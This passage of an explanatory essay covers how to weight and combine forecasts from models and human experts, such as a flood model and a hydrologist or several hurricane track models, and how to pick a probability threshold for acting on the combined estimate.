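The rest of the weight goes to source 2. Suppose the model's typical error is 10 cm, the hydrologist's is 15 cm, and the correlation is 0.3. The model's weight is (225 − 45) / (100 + 225 − 90), or 77%. The variance of the combined error is

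*s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂),

which gives a typical error of 9.3 cm. The hydrologist is clearly the worse forecaster, but including her still makes the forecast slightly better than the model's alone. The table shows how this depends on the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
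| 0 | 69% | 8.3 cm | 9.0 cm |
| 0.3 | 77% | 9.3 cm | 10.2 cm |
| 0.67 | 100% | 10.0 cm | 11.5 cm |
| 0.8 | 124% | 9.8 cm | 11.9 cm |

In the last row, the hydrologist's weight is −24%. A negative weight can work in principle, because when both sources err in the same direction she usually errs by more, so the gap between them helps to estimate the shared error. But the method is fragile because it depends on knowing the correlation accurately, so a town that gets a negative weight should normally use zero.

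The NAM, a US weather model, had hurricane track errors about 50% larger than the GFS's, the same ratio as in the table. Brennan advised against using the NAM for hurricanes at all. The formula supports this advice if the two models' errors were correlated at about two-thirds or more, which is plausible for models from the same weather service.

For probabilities, the town can extend the recalibration curve to two sources:

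log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × model's log-odds + *b*₂ × hydrologist's log-odds.

Past floods determine *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂. The two weights don't have to add up to 1, so the combined estimate can be higher or lower than both sources' estimates when the record supports it.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Nobody knows the exact sizes of the errors or their correlation, so people estimate the weights from past cases. In economics, simple averages have beaten carefully estimated weights so often that researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, 2009) attributes it to errors in the estimated weights.

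The benefit of estimating weights depends on how much the sources differ in accuracy. With errors of 10 and 15 cm, estimated weights should beat equal ones after fewer than ten independent past cases. With errors of 10 and 11 cm and the same correlation, the best weight on the better source is 57%, which only reduces the combined error from 8.47 cm to 8.43 cm. The town would need about 100 independent cases before estimated weights were likely to beat equal ones. Sources that people seriously consider combining are often about that close in accuracy. Estimating weights for ten sources takes far more cases, and the weights may be out of date as soon as a developer changes one of the models.

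A good compromise is to ignore the correlation, as Smith and Wallis recommend, and weight each source by one divided by its squared error. In the original example, this gives the model 69% of the weight instead of 77%, and the combined error is 9.4 cm, close to the lowest possible.

### Weighting experts by test questions

When experts have no track record to compare, an analyst can create a short one using Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The analyst asks them test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

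The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Out of 20 true values, about two should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. If four do, and the values are otherwise spread evenly above and below the medians, the score is 0.62. If six do, it is 0.10, and if twelve do, it is about one in a million. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so an expert who gives uselessly wide ranges gets little weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

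With equally narrow ranges, an expert with six misses gets only about a sixth of the weight of one with four, although a difference of two misses in 20 questions can easily be luck. Still, the method has a respectable record. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when judged on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 when judged on questions held back, which is the fairer test. Both tests use an index that rewards narrow ranges as well as calibration, so the results matter less to someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises.

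You can give the same test to a flood model that produces ranges. The questions should be about floods that were not in its training data and that the hydrologist doesn't remember.

### What happened when hurricane forecasters combined models

The US National Hurricane Center runs both simple and weighted combinations of models. TVCA, its simple average for Atlantic tracks, gives every available model the same weight. HCCA, its corrected consensus, uses unequal weights based on a set of past forecasts (Simon, Penny and colleagues, *A description of the real-time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*). Because HCCA also corrects for the models' biases, its wind-speed forecast can be higher than any of theirs.

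In 2025, HCCA's Atlantic track errors were 11% to 15% smaller than TVCA's at every lead time, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. But on Atlantic wind speed, HCCA and the equivalent simple average were within a knot of each other throughout, and over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, TVCA was slightly better for tracks at the longer lead times. Florida State University's weighted combination beat TVCA on Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead in 2025, but its five-day error was 21% larger than TVCA's. Weights are hardest to estimate at five days because few storms last long enough to provide cases, though HCCA still beat TVCA at five days that year.

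DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than HCCA up to four days ahead, so the best policy for those forecasts would have been to use it alone. But Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, recalls that for most of 2025 forecasters didn't know how much weight to give the new model.

The National Hurricane Center has since added DeepMind's model to its simple averages, but its June 2026 list does not include the model among HCCA's inputs. This may be because a weighted combination needs a model's past forecasts to set its weight, whereas a simple average can include a new model immediately. If the list stayed the same all season, HCCA's good wind-speed forecasts in 2026 did not come from DeepMind's model. The disadvantage of a simple average is that it weights every model equally, so in TVCA, which has six members, the model with the best recent record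 gets only a sixth of the weight.

### Pooling people and models

Combining models with people has produced smaller gains. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe a competition that a US intelligence research agency ran in 2019. Their 547 paid participants forecast 398 questions on subjects such as oil prices, flu cases and battle deaths. For some questions, randomly chosen participants could see a simple statistical model's projection.

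The combined forecasts of people who could see the projections had a 6% better Brier score than those of people who could not. Adding the models' own forecasts to the pool improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Letting people use the projections while they forecast therefore helped more than adding the models' forecasts afterwards, though none of these effects was statistically significant on its own. Individually, only the more skilled forecasters benefited from seeing the projections.

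The whole system's best Brier score was about 10% better than that of a control group working without models, but only about 3% of that difference came from adding the models to the pool. About 31% came from a better way of combining people's forecasts, and the rest came from adding the system's own participants to those of the control group.

This is a little surprising, because the models and the unaided crowd did well on different questions. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.3, which suggests there was more to gain from combining them. One explanation is that many participants had already used the projections, so the pool contained much of what the models could add. The models also made a few terrible forecasts, some because of faulty data.

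The best version of the system counted a model as eight average forecasters on questions with a clear data series and as four on other questions. The model therefore had the most influence when few people had answered. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted some of the human forecasts to simulate a shortage, including the models limited the loss of accuracy. A town with one hydrologist has such a shortage, but it shouldn't copy the eight-to-one weighting, because the study's forecasters were online workers and its hydrologist is a specialist.

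The right weights can depend on how far ahead the forecast is. In *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people to predict when flu hospitalisations would peak in ten US states in the winter of 2023/24, and how high. They trained one model on surveillance data alone and another on the same data plus these predictions, with equal weight on each. The second model was better at forecasting more than four weeks ahead, but worse at forecasting one to four weeks ahead near the peak.

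People's predictions of the peak kept the blended model from projecting runaway growth. This helped in the long run, but it made the forecasts too low during the weeks when hospitalisations were growing explosively. McAndrew and colleagues suggest giving surveillance data more weight up to four weeks ahead and people's predictions more weight after that. The four-week boundary is uncertain because it is based on only one season of data, but the general idea is sensible.

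### When averaging misleads

Averaging works best when sources predict roughly the same outcome and their random errors cancel out, but it can fail badly when they predict different outcomes. On 30 September 2015, the European weather centre's model predicted that Hurricane Joaquin would turn out to sea near Bermuda, while the other main models predicted landfall in the Carolinas or the mid-Atlantic states. MPR News' *Hurricane Joaquin* (2015) quotes the forecasters explaining that the official track lay close to the combined forecasts. It therefore followed a path that none of these models predicted, well east of those that showed landfall but still far west of the European one.

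Joaquin struck the central Bahamas as a major hurricane but missed the US East Coast. In *An Analysis of Model Track Forecast Errors in Hurricane Joaquin (2015)*, Brennan, Penny and Majumdar (2016) report that the official forecasts and most models had larger errors than usual, but the European model did not. Anyone who left the European model out of an average because it was an outlier would have lost the best forecast.

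In a 2017 presentation, Brennan describes the alternative, a "selective consensus" that leaves out the models a forecaster thinks are wrong, but warns that identifying them is very difficult. The forecasts for Joaquin seem to have differed because the GFS simulated a shallow storm, which the deeper winds could not steer properly, while the European model simulated a deeper one. A forecaster needs a difference of this kind, which observations might settle, before choosing between two groups of models, because the number of models in each group isn't enough to go on.

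The same problem arose with Isaias. KJZZ reports that the physics-based models initially pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed towards the western Florida Panhandle. Averaging the two positions would have put the landfall on the coast of Alabama, a state neither forecast pointed to.

Averaging the probabilities for each place is better than averaging the storm's predicted positions. Suppose one model gives a coastal town a 60% chance of hurricane-force winds and another gives it 2%. If the two models are equally credible and only one can be right about the track, the town's risk is the average of the two, 31%. Averaging the log-odds gives 15%, which is too low here because that method treats two separate possibilities as imprecise versions of the same one.

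A broken source also makes an average misleading. If the flood model's 40% comes from a stuck river gauge, the town should use the hydrologist's 10%, not the combined 21%. The Swiss avalanche forecasters likewise leave the model's draft out of the mean on rainy days. With three or more sources, the median gives some protection against faults that nobody has noticed. If the estimates are 10%, 12% and a faulty 90%, the mean is 37% but the median is 12%. However, a source should be left out only for a fault in its data or method, since an unusual estimate may be correct.

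### The probability at which to act

The barriers cost the town *C*, whether or not the river floods. Without them, the expected avoidable loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a flood and *L* is the damage that the barriers would prevent. The town should therefore put them up when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

This is the action threshold. *L* excludes damage that would happen even with the barriers. *C* should include indirect costs, such as people taking the next warning less seriously after a false alarm. The rule assumes that the town wants the lowest average cost over many decisions. If a single flood could ruin the town, it should act at a lower probability.

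Suppose the barriers cost $100,000, which we count as 1 unit. The table shows what the town should do for different avoidable losses. The last column gives the weight that the model's forecast must have in the log-odds average for the barriers to be worthwhile.

| Avoidable loss | Action threshold | Decision at the equal-weight estimate of 21% | Weight the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | Put up the barriers | None |
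| 8 | 12.5% | Put up the barriers | 14% |
| 4 | 25% | Leave them down | 61% |
| 2 | 50% | Leave them down | No weight is enough |

If the loss is 12 or 2, the town can act without settling the disagreement, because both estimates are on the same side of the threshold.

With a loss of 8, putting up the barriers is right if the model deserves at least 14% of the weight. The town can therefore decide without knowing whether the model is better than the hydrologist. A reasonable local record is enough to justify that much weight, unless there is a specific reason to distrust the model today, such as the stuck gauge.

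With a loss of 4, the model needs more than 61% of the weight, so the town needs evidence that the model is the better source. Similar records over a few dozen floods don't provide that evidence. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is exactly 25%, so the choice of formula also affects the decision. The decision is therefore a close call, however elaborate the formula.

Earlier checks can also change an estimate instead of its weight. Suppose the river has flooded on only 25% of the days when the model said 40%. The town should then replace the 40% with 25% before combining the estimates. Averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives 16%. The barriers are still worthwhile if the avoidable loss is 8. If the loss is 4, no weighting of the two estimates gives a probability above the threshold.

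### What to do when the answer is still unclear

More information is worth paying for if it could change the decision. Suppose the avoidable loss is 4 and the town starts from 21%. If it leaves the barriers down, its expected loss is about 0.86. Someone could drive upstream this evening to measure the river, which is high before 80% of floods but also on 20% of other evenings. A high reading would raise the probability to 52%, and the town would put up the barriers. A low one would reduce it to 6%, and the town would leave them down. There is a 33% chance of a high reading and a 4.3% chance of a flood after a low one, so the expected cost is now

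0.33 × 1 + 0.043 × 4 = 0.50.

The reading is therefore worth up to 0.36, or $36,000, far more than the cost of the drive. If the avoidable loss were 40, however, the threshold would be 2.5%. The town should then put up the barriers even after a low reading, so it would have no reason to wait for the reading.

The reason for the disagreement is often the most useful information. The model's forecast may be based on a full reservoir upstream, while the hydrologist believes the reservoir has room for the rain. Checking with the dam operator would then improve the estimate more than any choice of weights.

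If the information will arrive late, the town can take a reversible step now. Moving the barriers to the riverbank this afternoon might cost 0.1 and let the town put them up after the evening reading. The total expected cost is then 0.60, compared with 0.86 for doing nothing and 1 for putting the barriers up immediately. This only works if there is still time to put them up after the reading. If that takes six hours and the water could arrive in five, waiting has the same effect as deciding not to put them up.

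Hurricane forecasters also change the official track gradually. Brennan gives the example of Hurricane Dennis in July 2005. When the models suddenly shifted west, forecasters moved the official track only part of the way, from the Florida Panhandle into Alabama. Within about 12 hours most of the models had moved back east, which left the official track near the middle of them and close to the path Dennis eventually took.

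When there is no time for either, the town needs a rule that it agreed beforehand. It could use the following.

1. Leave out a source only if a check has found a fault in its data or if the case is of a kind it wasn't designed for.
2. Combine the remaining estimates with equal weights until the local record is long enough to justify others.
3. If the sources are on opposite sides of the threshold, move the barriers to the riverbank and ask both the hydrologist and the model's operators what could explain the difference.
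4. If the disagreement remains at the deadline, follow the combined estimate. If that is too close to the threshold to be decisive, choose the option whose failure would cost less.

The town can easily work out the last step in advance. If the avoidable loss is 8, putting up the barriers when the true probability is 10% costs an average of 0.2 more than leaving them down. Leaving them down when the true probability is 40% costs an average of 2.2 more than putting them up, so the town should put them up. If the avoidable loss is 4, either mistake costs an average of 0.6 more than the right choice, so the town can choose either option when it writes the rule.

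Agreeing on the rule early stops officials from choosing weights that justify what they already wanted to do. It also lets the town check each year whether following the model, the hydrologist or a different average would have cost less than applying the rule to its past forecasts.
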